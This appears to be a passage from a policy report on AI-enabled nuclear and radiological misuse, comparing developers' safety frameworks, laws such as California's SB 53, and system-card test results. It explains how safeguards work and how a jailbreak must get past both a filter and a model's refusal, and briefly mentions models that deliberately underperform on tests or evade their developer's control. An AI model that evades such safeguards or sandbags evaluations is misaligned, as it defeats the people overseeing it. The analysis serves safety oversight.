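The Forum mentions that developers could remove certain information from models and use classifiers to flag keywords as safeguards. Lackner and Kara want developers to prevent their models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive matters such as a facility's layout. They consider it unrealistic to expect AI safeguards to stop every form of misuse, because nuclear facilities are varied and secretive and people use models in many ways.

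Some requests should be fairly easy to recognise. A classifier does not need secret knowledge to flag a question about where a particular nuclear plant's security is weakest, or a request to impersonate a plant manager in a message to staff. A safeguard that caught only blunt requests like these would still be useful against the less sophisticated attackers who have the most to gain from AI.

Requests to analyse public documents are much harder to judge. A resident who opposes a new reactor may ask a model to read a thousand pages of licensing documents and find flaws in the safety case, and a safety engineer may ask for much the same thing. Keywords will not distinguish these users from an attacker, since all of them use the same terms. A user's purpose may only become clear from what they do next.

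Monitoring a whole task would work better than judging each message, because the danger comes from combining information. When an AI agent gathers documents over several hours, the developer can see what it has collected and what it has concluded from them. A collection that narrows to the guards and barriers at one site is more suspicious than any single document in it. Reviewing whole tasks takes more resources, and site operators who use AI to find weaknesses in their own security would trigger many false alarms unless they had vetted access.

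Existing nuclear safeguards may not cover these cases. Anthropic has not said whether its nuclear classifier would flag a plan to rob or sabotage a facility, and OpenAI's first-stage classifier for GPT-6 Astra is not designed to detect plans for physical attacks.

Developers would also need to measure whether such safeguards are necessary. OpenAI's nuclear exams included questions on theft and sabotage, but they were multiple-choice tests of a model's knowledge. A more informative study would give volunteers the public documents of an invented facility, let half of them use a model, and ask nuclear security experts to grade their plans without knowing who had used the model. The study would not expose any real site's secrets, but the researchers would still have to keep the best plans confidential, because an idea that works against an invented facility might work against a real one.

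### Public information about nuclear sites

The nuclear sector publishes a lot about itself. Lackner and Kara mention regulatory applications, environmental assessments and legal proceedings, which together contain detailed information about facilities and their systems. Speakers on the December panel thought this openness distinguished nuclear power from other critical infrastructure.

The Forum suggests that the openness of this material may have posed less risk when readers had to work through it by hand. Until recently, people often had to request documents individually, and most would-be attackers lacked the patience or technical background to read so many. A regulator that approved each document for release may never have considered what someone could learn from all of them together, although US classification officials have long recognised this problem with weapons information.

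Publishing less about nuclear sites would withhold information from people who live near a reactor and have good reasons to want it. It would also limit outside scrutiny, which sometimes finds problems that operators have missed or ignored. The October report from Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, named sites with safety shortfalls, including Sellafield and Hartlepool, which puts public pressure on their owners to improve. Withdrawing documents would also do little about copies that people have already downloaded or that developers have used to train models.

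The alternative is to leave the documents public and restrict what models do with them. A local campaigner could then read an environmental assessment but might not get a model's help in understanding it, while a well-funded attacker could hire someone to read it or use an open-weight model. A better approach might be for models to explain individual documents freely and become more cautious when a user combines many of them to study a site's security.

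Lackner and Kara say that states may need to discuss how to balance transparency against security, but they don't say where the balance should lie. It probably has to differ by type of information. The public benefits greatly from the publication of safety records and environmental effects, but little from that of detailed security arrangements. It is harder to decide whether to publish engineering descriptions that help residents assess the risk of an accident but could also help a saboteur cause one.

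### Who should act

The Frontier Model Forum says there is substantial uncertainty about which further measures are necessary and which industry is best placed to carry them out. Lackner and Kara are more definite, concluding that both communities share the responsibility but that it will fall disproportionately on nuclear security professionals. The December panellists stressed that nuclear security remains the responsibility of each state, which is also the established international position.

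In April 2026, the James Martin Center brought together more than 100 experts at Asilomar, California, including people from the AI industry, national laboratories and governments. The resulting statement, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), says that frontier developers bear "a special responsibility" for anticipating nuclear and biological risks. It says they should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks increase. The conference's secretariat adopted the principles itself, so they do not bind any company that attended.

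| | What AI developers should do | What the nuclear sector should do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | Help develop threat models and tests; consider safeguards on models | Test and strengthen physical and cyber security; consider tighter control of information |
| Lackner and Kara, December 2025 | Stop models from reconstructing sensitive information; explain what models can do | Take the larger share of responsibility; adapt security continually as AI changes |
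| Berke and colleagues, June 2026 | Assess capabilities before release; support stronger oversight as risks increase | No separate duties, but the principles call for resilience against AI-enhanced theft and sabotage |

Lackner and Kara make two recommendations. The first is informal, continuing contact between AI developers and the nuclear security community, perhaps through regular private meetings that a civil society group would organise. Few people are experts in both fields, and Lackner and Kara hope the meetings would train more.

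Their other recommendation is to make nuclear security less static, because a fixed checklist can't keep up with changes in AI. They propose starting with five areas: control of data, physical and cyber risks considered together, stronger cyber security, supply chains, and deception of staff. The last would include training employees to recognise AI-powered attempts to recruit them. All five are sensible, but the recommendations contain no deadlines, costs or order of priority, and a regulator would have to do much more work to turn them into requirements.

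Governments could do that work through the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the treaty that defines Category I. Its parties will hold a review conference in 2027, and the VCDNP brought diplomats together in November 2026 to help them prepare. The conference would be a natural place for states to consider whether their security rules still make sense when attackers have AI, although they would have to agree on any change.

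### What the Forum and others have done since

The Forum continues its nuclear work through a permanent programme, the AI-Nuclear workstream. The Forum said in its January update that future work might include developing shared threat models with governments and civil society, designing tests that use no sensitive or classified information, and creating more opportunities to share threat information. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page gives the programme a wider remit than the workshops had, covering radiological as well as nuclear threats, which would allow it to return to radioactive sources.

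The Forum does not appear to have published anything from this programme since January 2026. Its newest framework, open for comments until 21 December, rates ways to bypass models' cyber safeguards. The lack of nuclear publications does not prove that work has stopped. The Forum says it will release nuclear material only after careful expert review, because publishing could give attackers useful information or draw their attention to the subject. It may have shared tests privately with its members, but there is no public sign of the tests it proposed, and none of the system cards covered so far reports using one.

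Other organisations held related meetings in 2026. In May the IAEA held a conference on computer security in the nuclear world, where the VCDNP organised a panel on regulating AI and computer security. The panel discussed AI models that are good at finding vulnerabilities and how the IAEA is helping member states respond. Mara Zarka of the VCDNP also presented a paper, written with Lackner, arguing that commercial AI systems could make attacks on nuclear facilities more feasible and potentially more dangerous. The VCDNP's *Posts with Tag* index of its AI work lists a virtual workshop the centre held in October on how people's interactions with AI affect insider risk, and a new report on regulating AI-enabled cyber threats.

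These meetings mostly covered cyber security and the use of AI inside the nuclear sector, topics the 2025 workshops had deliberately left out. There appears to be no public record of a second joint event between the Forum and the VCDNP, or of a panel with both AI developers and the World Institute for Nuclear Security.

AI companies and the nuclear industry also meet elsewhere. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reports that 13 AI and technology companies registered for the IAEA's December 2025 symposium, along with 23 nuclear operators and 29 regulators. But the symposium was about AI and nuclear energy, where the two industries have a commercial interest in each other. Two days after it opened, non-government experts from the United States and China met at the VCDNP's offices to discuss possible cooperation in the same field, according to GCSP's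 *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026). Contacts between the two countries could also matter for preventing misuse, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The regular private exchange that Lackner and Kara proposed does not seem to exist yet, judging by public information. In her May presentation, Zarka again recommended informal communication channels. In June, Herzog and colleagues called for a standing forum in which developers and outside experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. This would go further than Lackner and Kara's proposal, since members could recommend limits on a model as well as exchange information about it. After nuclear policy professionals spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area, Murphy argued in *Two Black Boxes* that they and AI developers urgently need to understand each other's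 fields better.

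## What company safety frameworks and laws require

The recommendations from the Forum's workshops are voluntary. Developers' own safety frameworks are firmer commitments, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Most frameworks mention nuclear and radiological weapons, but a developer can probably satisfy both its framework and the laws without ever testing its models for nuclear risks.

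*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Six listed CBRN threats: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Meta and OpenAI covered only chemical and biological weapons; OpenAI had made nuclear and radiological risk a research category in April 2025. Magic, Naver and G42 mentioned only biological or biochemical threats, and Cohere listed no CBRN threats. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its voluntary policy.

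### Anthropic's two documents

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had one threshold for CBRN weapons. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect the following March added a second. A model reached the first, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. It reached the second, CBRN-4, if it could substantially advance weapons development by a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams.

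CBRN-4 mattered particularly for nuclear weapons, because it committed Anthropic to watching for help to the states best able to get fissile material.

Reaching a threshold required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. According to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company planned in late 2024 to have four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and rapid response to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). It described them as protection against CBRN misuse in general.

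The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its two weapons thresholds, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is close to CBRN-3 without the radiological and nuclear parts. CB-2 concerns a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The thresholds almost certainly changed in version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, since Anthropic lists no such change for any later version.

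Anthropic does not give a reason in the policy or its changelog, which links to a separate post for the thinking behind the rewrite. The best clue is a footnote on catastrophic risk. By this the company means the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and for CB-2 it sets the threshold at events at least as bad as COVID-19. A dirty bomb would fall far short of that, and a crude nuclear device in a city, though a historic disaster, might also fall short.

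Anthropic may also have decided not to keep a threshold it couldn't test for without the NNSA. The rewrite took effect three days before the president's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, so it was not a reaction to that order, although the dispute with the Pentagon had already begun.

Another threshold in the policy could in theory cover nuclear weapons. It applies to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in sensitive fields, and Anthropic gives weapons development as an example. But for now, when evaluating models for this threshold, the company tests only whether they can speed up AI research.

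The rewrite also weakened the promise attached to the thresholds. Until 2026, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The policy includes no equivalent plan for nuclear weapons, so it would not stop Anthropic from switching off the classifier it built with the NNSA.

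Anthropic addresses nuclear and radiological risk in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before California's law took effect. Anthropic says the framework describes how it assesses and mitigates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, AI sabotage and loss of control, with a tiered system for evaluating models against each risk. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it uses the framework to comply with both California's law and the European Union's code of practice.

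Anthropic's voluntary safety framework and its legal compliance framework define catastrophe differently. Only the compliance framework uses California's definition, which has a threshold of harm to more than 50 people. A dirty bomb that seriously injured 60 people could therefore count as catastrophic under the compliance framework but not under the voluntary one.

This is only partly a downgrade, because California law requires Anthropic to comply with the framework it publishes, whereas Anthropic can rewrite the voluntary policy whenever its board agrees, as it did five times between February and July 2026. But the voluntary policy has more influence on what the public sees. The Opus 5 card has a long chapter of evaluations under that policy, including chemical and biological ones, but no heading for nuclear or radiological risk.

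Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain how it chose the threats it assesses. The report would be a good place to explain why those threats no longer include nuclear weapons.

### One threshold for four kinds of weapon

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, still combines all four kinds of weapon in its main weapons threshold. A model reaches this "critical capability level" if it gives attackers with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the level even if it is no more helpful than competing models.

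In version 3.1 of its safety framework, published in April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google doesn't define either term numerically, but a dirty bomb seems to fit the lower level and a nuclear explosion the higher one.

At the critical level, Google recommends that developers secure a model's weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Before releasing the model outside the company, Google must develop safeguards against the dangerous capability, test them, and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A model at the tracked level goes through a similar process without the safety case, and Google recommends no particular level of security for its weights.

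Google allows itself wide discretion in deciding what risk is acceptable. It may consider whether comparable models with weaker safeguards are already available, in which case its own release would add little danger. It may also consider the frequency and severity of past related events. No terrorist has detonated a nuclear device, so the case for strong nuclear safeguards would look weak on frequency alone.

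A combined threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons doesn't show which of them the developer examined. Google tests for the threats in its reference scenarios, but its framework does not list those scenarios. If every scenario were biological, Google could report that a model had not reached the CBRN level without having learned anything about nuclear risk. If a model reached the level because of its biological abilities, Google would have to add safeguards, but it could reasonably aim them at biology. The level also applies only to attackers with low to medium resources, which excludes most states with serious weapons programmes.

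Microsoft has a combined four-level scale, according to the text METR reproduced in December 2025. At the low level, a model refuses to help or gives only public information. At the medium level, it gives an expert some help with a known threat. It reaches the high level if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a new threat, or to someone with a general scientific education working on a known one. The critical level covers highly dangerous new threats and models that significantly lower the barriers for people with little skill. Microsoft uses the result to decide which safeguards to apply and whether to deploy the model.

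This scale seems to fit biology better than nuclear weapons. A new pathogen could be much worse than any known one, but a terrorist group would do enormous damage even with the oldest and crudest type of nuclear bomb. The scale also ranks users mainly by skill, although access to material is a larger barrier than knowledge of weapon design. It isn't obvious which level would apply to a model that taught a novice everything about weapon design, because the novice would still need the material. In defining its low level, Microsoft also assumes that public information is safe to repeat, but under US classification rules a combination of public facts can be secret.

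Amazon's framework also has a category for CBRN weapons. If tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the development team must apply "appropriate safeguards". METR found that Amazon had set conditions for halting a model's deployment but none for halting its development.

Amazon's published research is more specific than its framework. Gupta and colleagues measured uplift separately for each of the four kinds of weapon and found radiological uplift, which a single CBRN score could have hidden. No framework described here requires developers to publish separate results for each kind of weapon.

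### Meta's and xAI's reliance on guarded material

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has no nuclear or radiological threshold. Its second version, from April 2026, classes both risks as "emerging", meaning that they may be catastrophic but Meta does not think it can evaluate them properly yet. Meta lists this category as an addition to its 2025 framework, so it was a small step towards covering both risks.

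Meta fully includes a risk in its framework only if the risk meets four criteria. These match OpenAI's criteria, except that Meta does not require a good test for the risk. Meta does not say which of the four nuclear risk fails. It argues that nuclear risk is limited more by access to materials than by access to expert information, and says it will keep talking to experts about "whether and how" to test for it.

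Meta's argument, like OpenAI's 2025 version, is much weaker for radiological risk, which Meta puts under the same heading. Meta does have a threshold for hacking that causes large-scale casualties, which could cover a cyberattack on a nuclear plant.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, relied on similar reasoning in its December 2025 framework but reached a firmer conclusion. xAI (2025) judged that its models did not substantially increase the likelihood of nuclear or radiological misuse and generally posed an acceptable risk. It gave two reasons. Government controls made it reasonably confident that its models had not trained on sensitive, non-public nuclear information, and strict security around nuclear material meant that nobody could act on anything relevant the models did produce.

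Both reasons have weaknesses. The NNSA can guard its own secrets, but it does not check xAI's training data, and a model might work out something sensitive from public documents. The second reason again wrongly assumes that radioactive sources are as well guarded as plutonium. xAI referred to "assessments to date" without describing any nuclear ones. The four benchmarks it listed covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its only numerical limit for weapons was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

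xAI replaced this document on 30 June 2026. In the new one, xAI (2026) treats CBRN as a single area of risk, promises filters for CBRN topics, and says it will release a model only if the risks are acceptable. The separate nuclear passage and the one-in-20 limit are gone. The new text covers radiological and nuclear weapons in more of its general commitments, but readers learn less about what xAI actually thinks of the danger. The old paragraph was open to criticism because it gave reasons.

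| Framework | Does it name nuclear and radiological risk? | Threshold | Safeguard it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | No | Two thresholds, for chemical and biological weapons only | None for nuclear or radiological risk |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes, within CBRN | Tiers of model capability | Mitigations, along with protection of model weights |
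| Google, April 2026 | Yes, within CBRN | Uplift to attackers with low to medium resources, causing "severe" harm; a lower level for "significant" harm | Tested safeguards before release; at the higher level, also a safety case and a recommended security level |
| Meta, April 2026 | Yes, as emerging risks | None | None; Meta will consult experts on whether and how to test |
| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | Yes, within CBRN | Four levels, based on the user's skill and the novelty of the threat | The level informs decisions on safeguards and deployment |
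| Amazon, as of December 2025 | Yes, within CBRN | A model that could guide malicious actors in developing CBRN weapons | "Appropriate safeguards" |
| xAI, June 2026 | Yes, within CBRN | Risk tiers, with no published figure | Refusal training and filters; release only if xAI finds the risk acceptable |

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, although National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions start later. A California State Assembly analysis calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The main duties fall on developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report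 for each model they release.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- It gave expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
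- It carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

A terrorist's nuclear bomb clearly qualifies, and so does a dirty bomb if it hurts enough people or its contamination does enough damage to property. The law therefore covers radiological misuse better than OpenAI's 2025 criteria or Anthropic's voluntary policy, which both focus on much larger disasters.

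The law covers the other nuclear threats less clearly. Helping someone steal uranium might count as assistance in creating a weapon, but the law does not mention theft of material. Physical sabotage of a reactor involves no weapon in the usual sense, though a prosecutor could argue that deliberately releasing radiation turns the plant into one. Sabotage by hacking falls under the second item only if the model acted without meaningful oversight. If a skilled human attacker directed the model throughout, the developer could argue that none of the three items applies. It is also unclear whether the law covers help for a state's weapons programme, because a state can build a bomb without causing an incident that kills 50 people.

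Once a risk falls within the definition, the developer's main duty is to explain its approach to that risk. The text that METR reproduces requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes this approach, including how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses those thresholds, and the provision does not list tests it must run or require a separate threshold for each kind of weapon.

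xAI's December 2025 framework shows how little this may demand. xAI said that it complied with the act and quoted the full legal definition, including its mention of nuclear weapons. It then devoted two sentences to nuclear and radiological risk, found the risk acceptable and listed no nuclear benchmark. A company's own statement doesn't prove that it met the law's requirements, but the framework did address the subject and explain its reasoning, which is most of what the law seems to ask.

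The duty to comply also gives developers an incentive to keep their commitments vague. A developer that promised a nuclear evaluation before every release would break the law if it skipped one, but a developer that promised only to "assess" CBRN risk would be much harder to catch in a violation. Anthropic supported the law partly because developers could no longer abandon their commitments quietly. That benefit is real, but it applies only to commitments specific enough for someone to notice when a company breaks them.

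### New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is the other main state law on frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the laws and bills it compares are converging in approach but differ in scope. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act imposes duties only on model developers. All the US bills in the comparison cover CBRN risk, so a developer subject to the New York law has to address nuclear and radiological weapons. It probably has about as much freedom to decide how as it would in California, and a framework that satisfies one state should need few changes on this subject to satisfy the other.

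The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI. Its safety and security chapter deals with "systemic risks" from the most capable models. Developers' frameworks take four of these risks from the chapter: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

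Under the Code, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk it identifies, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For CBRN risk, a developer would need a measurable capability threshold and a way to tell whether a model had crossed it. It could not simply write that it considers the risk acceptable because governments guard plutonium. California, by contrast, lets a developer define its thresholds more or less as it likes.

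But the Code's requirement applies to each systemic risk, and CBRN counts as a single risk, so a measurable biological tier seems to be enough to meet it. OpenAI took roughly this approach in its 2026 governance framework, where the upper two CBRN tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. A European regulator could fairly ask why a CBRN assessment omits radiological and nuclear weapons, but until one does, developers have little reason to write nuclear tiers.

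xAI's June 2026 framework follows the Code's terminology and includes a hint of what a nuclear test might look like. xAI says that it conducts "state-of-the-art" evaluations for each systemic risk, and that these may include "proxy evaluations for classified materials". A proxy evaluation is an unclassified test meant to give a rough idea of how a model would do on secret material. The nuclear exams that Jake Hecla wrote for OpenAI are a fair example. xAI lists proxy evaluations as one option among several, so its framework does not commit it to running one.

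### Should the rules require a nuclear test?

The best argument against compulsory testing is that most companies would do it badly without classified reference answers. They would probably run another multiple-choice exam and put a reassuring paragraph in a system card. A developer that admits it can't measure the risk, as Meta does, at least describes its position accurately.

This argument is weaker for radiological misuse and theft, where regulators could require tests that use no secret data. For weapon design, they could ask each developer to say whether a government agency has tested its model, without revealing the results. Some agencies might object even to that, but the NNSA allowed Anthropic to disclose its participation in 2024.

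A simpler reform would be to require developers to report a separate conclusion for each of the four kinds of CBRN weapon, instead of one rating for all four. This would add almost no work. A company that had tested only for biological risk would have to write "not tested" next to nuclear and radiological.

The frameworks' weakness goes beyond nuclear risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are not surprising, and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since. But lawmakers have built their rules around these documents, and a law that requires a developer to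 follow its framework won't add much protection against nuclear misuse if the framework barely mentions nuclear risk.

A national law might not require developers to test their models for nuclear risk. Congress has not adopted a federal transparency framework, but Anthropic has proposed one that would require the largest developers to publish how they assess and mitigate serious risks, including radiological and nuclear harms. That is more than Anthropic's own voluntary policy now covers. The proposal leaves specific technical methods out of the law because they might soon be out of date. A developer could therefore comply with a well-written explanation of why it had not run a test.

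## What Google, Amazon and xAI report about their own tests and filters

Google, Amazon and xAI all report on CBRN risk when they release a major model, but they differ widely in how much they test for nuclear and radiological risks. Google had outside specialists test Gemini 3 Pro for both risks. Amazon ran a large study that found radiological uplift from one of its models. xAI said it had not tested Grok 4 for either risk. All three companies publish numerical scores for biology and chemistry, but they summarise any nuclear or radiological findings in a few sentences.

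### Google's nuclear and radiological findings

Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, already included nuclear questions. Experts led open-ended questioning on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, according to a comparison of system cards by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The multiple-choice tests covered only biology and chemistry.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives separate nuclear and radiological findings. Google again used multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and also had experts red-team the model. The experts designed attack scenarios and divided each into stages. For each stage, they had a short summary of what someone could learn from the internet alone, and they tried to get Gemini to provide more than that. This comes closer to measuring uplift than OpenAI's nuclear exams,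 although experts asked the questions and the comparison used a written summary instead of a person searching the web.

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro offered minimal uplift in all four domains to attackers with low to medium resources. For radiological, biological and chemical weapons, the main benefit was saving time, because the answers lacked practical detail or put steps in the wrong order. Google describes the nuclear answers as generally accurate and actionable, but says they added little to what is on the web.

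The reassuring nuclear conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the comparison with the web. If the web offers the same help, it is fair to call the model's uplift small. But the comparison is only as reliable as the experts' summaries, and an untrained attacker might not have found or recognised the right pages. Google also doesn't say whether anyone with access to classified information checked the answers for secrets.

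Outside testers ran their own radiological and nuclear evaluations and rated Gemini's potential for malicious misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades from minimal to catastrophic. They found its answers too incomplete and too hard to act on to provide significant uplift. Google says this matches its internal results, although its own red team had called the nuclear answers actionable. Both descriptions could be right if Gemini helped with individual stages but not with a whole plan. Google DeepMind does not name the testers, define "moderate" or say how many questions the testers asked.

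Google also considered early results from a biology laboratory trial in which some novices could use language models and others had only the internet. It cites no equivalent nuclear trial. Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and repeated only some testing on the final version.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach Google's critical level for CBRN, or the lower alert threshold meant to give early warning. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too. Google changed its method in the meantime to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to capability alone, so the newer model's better result doesn't mean it was less capable. Google doesn't say in the Gemini 3 Pro report which of the four kinds of weapon caused the earlier alert.

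Google published less about nuclear risk with its next model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a single finding for all four domains. Gemini 3 Pro had provided "accurate and occasionally actionable" information, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro could provide "highly accurate and actionable" information. Google still judged that the information lacked the novelty or detail attackers would need at critical stages, and placed the model below the alert threshold. The model had evidently improved, but the card doesn't show whether it improved in nuclear engineering or in another field, such as virology.

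Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, is much longer. About a dozen pages deal with CBRN, including external testing and whether the model noticed that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. The headings there do not separate nuclear from biological risk. The report has a heading for how well Google's safeguards cover CBRN as a whole, but its headings for jailbreak resistance name only cybersecurity and "Chemical & Biological Harm". On 28 October Google announced a newer model, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) describes in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as the company's strongest.

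Google is vague about which safeguards apply to nuclear requests. It released Gemini 3 Pro with CBRN protections as a precaution, and said that its guardrails "may include" query filters and training. Gemini is supposed to withhold answers that would concretely help with an attack, but may give information that is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. These descriptions leave unclear how it should treat nuclear answers that are actionable but not new.

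### Amazon's two evaluations

Amazon's 2025 report on Nova Premier, then its most capable multimodal model, gives a CBRN result that rests on biology and chemistry. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, used four sets of questions:

| Question set | Questions | Nova Premier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 1,273 | 84% |
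| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 408 | 66% |
| Faulty laboratory procedures, multiple choice | 108 | 48% |
| Faulty laboratory procedures, written answers | 800 | 23% |

The paper mentions radiochemistry among the topics of the multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge but gives no separate score for it. Some questions may therefore have involved radioactive material, but hardly enough to support a conclusion about dirty bombs.

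The expert testing was narrower still. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three specialists scored each response blind, though the paper doesn't say whether that means they couldn't see each other's marks or didn't know which model had written the response. Nova Premier gave direct answers to 78 prompts, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61 per cent failure rate, which implies that the experts thought about 72 of the 120 prompts should definitely have been refused.

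The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. Amazon declared the model safe to release. These results appear under a CBRN heading, but they provide no evidence about nuclear weapons, though they provide a good deal about biology.

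Krishna and colleagues report no nuclear result, but Amazon may have done some nuclear testing that it left out of their paper. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says that specialised third parties tested the model on chemical, biological and nuclear threat scenarios, and that Amazon used the findings to improve it.

Amazon tested its next model much more broadly. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated tests still covered only biology and chemistry. But Nemesys also ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants that reached conclusions on all four domains. The study found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters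 and monitoring for the relevant topics.

The study put Nova 2.0 Lite below the risk threshold for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and below the CBRN threshold overall. A model can provide radiological uplift and still fall below Amazon's overall threshold, which requires it to let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, much more than writing a better plan.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern, but the two papers may well describe overlapping work, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Unlike Gupta and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues report no retest after Amazon strengthened the safeguards. They also omit the size of the radiological effect and the number of participants in each domain.

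Amazon took the low nuclear, chemical and biological results as confirmation that its existing safeguards worked. That may be so, but the model might instead have known too little to help, or the nuclear task might have been too hard for advice to make much difference. Amazon would need to compare the protected model with an unprotected one to tell these explanations apart.

### xAI's filters and instructions

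xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states, "We do not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities," and gives much the same reasons as the company's later framework. xAI did test biology and chemistry. On a virology troubleshooting test where human experts average 22 per cent, Grok 4 scored 60 per cent through the programming interface (API) that businesses use and 71 per cent on the web.

xAI therefore added filters to all its Grok 4 products for requests about biological and chemical weapons. For nuclear and radiological requests, the card names no filter. It relies on the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, in addition to the model's general safety training. The Future of Life Institute records the same division in its comparison.

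A separate filter is usually stronger than an instruction. xAI's filters are AI models used only to recognise and reject certain kinds of request. An instruction in the system prompt works only through Grok, the model the user is trying to manipulate. Someone asking about a biological weapon needs wording that gets past both the filter and Grok's tendency to refuse, while someone asking about a nuclear weapon only has to overcome the refusal.

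Suppose a jailbreak overcomes the model's refusal once in 100 attempts, and a filter misses one dangerous request in 20. If the failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 2,000 attempts. In practice the second barrier would still help, but by less than this, because wording obscure enough to get past one model often gets past another.

A filter limited to one subject misses anything outside it, and a filter that reads only the request can't catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. Giving the model an instruction takes almost no extra resources, and the model can consider the whole conversation when applying it.

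xAI's tests suggest that its instructions worked quite well. With the refusal policy in the system prompt, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, and at most about 1 per cent when xAI added jailbreaks. The requests covered many kinds of crime, however, and xAI gives no separate figure for nuclear or radiological ones.

The company also trains its models to refuse, which is harder for an outsider to undo than an instruction in a prompt. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes safety training that covers requests for help with all four kinds of weapon. By April 2026, according to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), this training included showing the model examples of reasoning about the refusal policy and rewarding it for handling both harmful and harmless requests correctly. The filters described in that card still covered only restricted chemical and biological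 knowledge.

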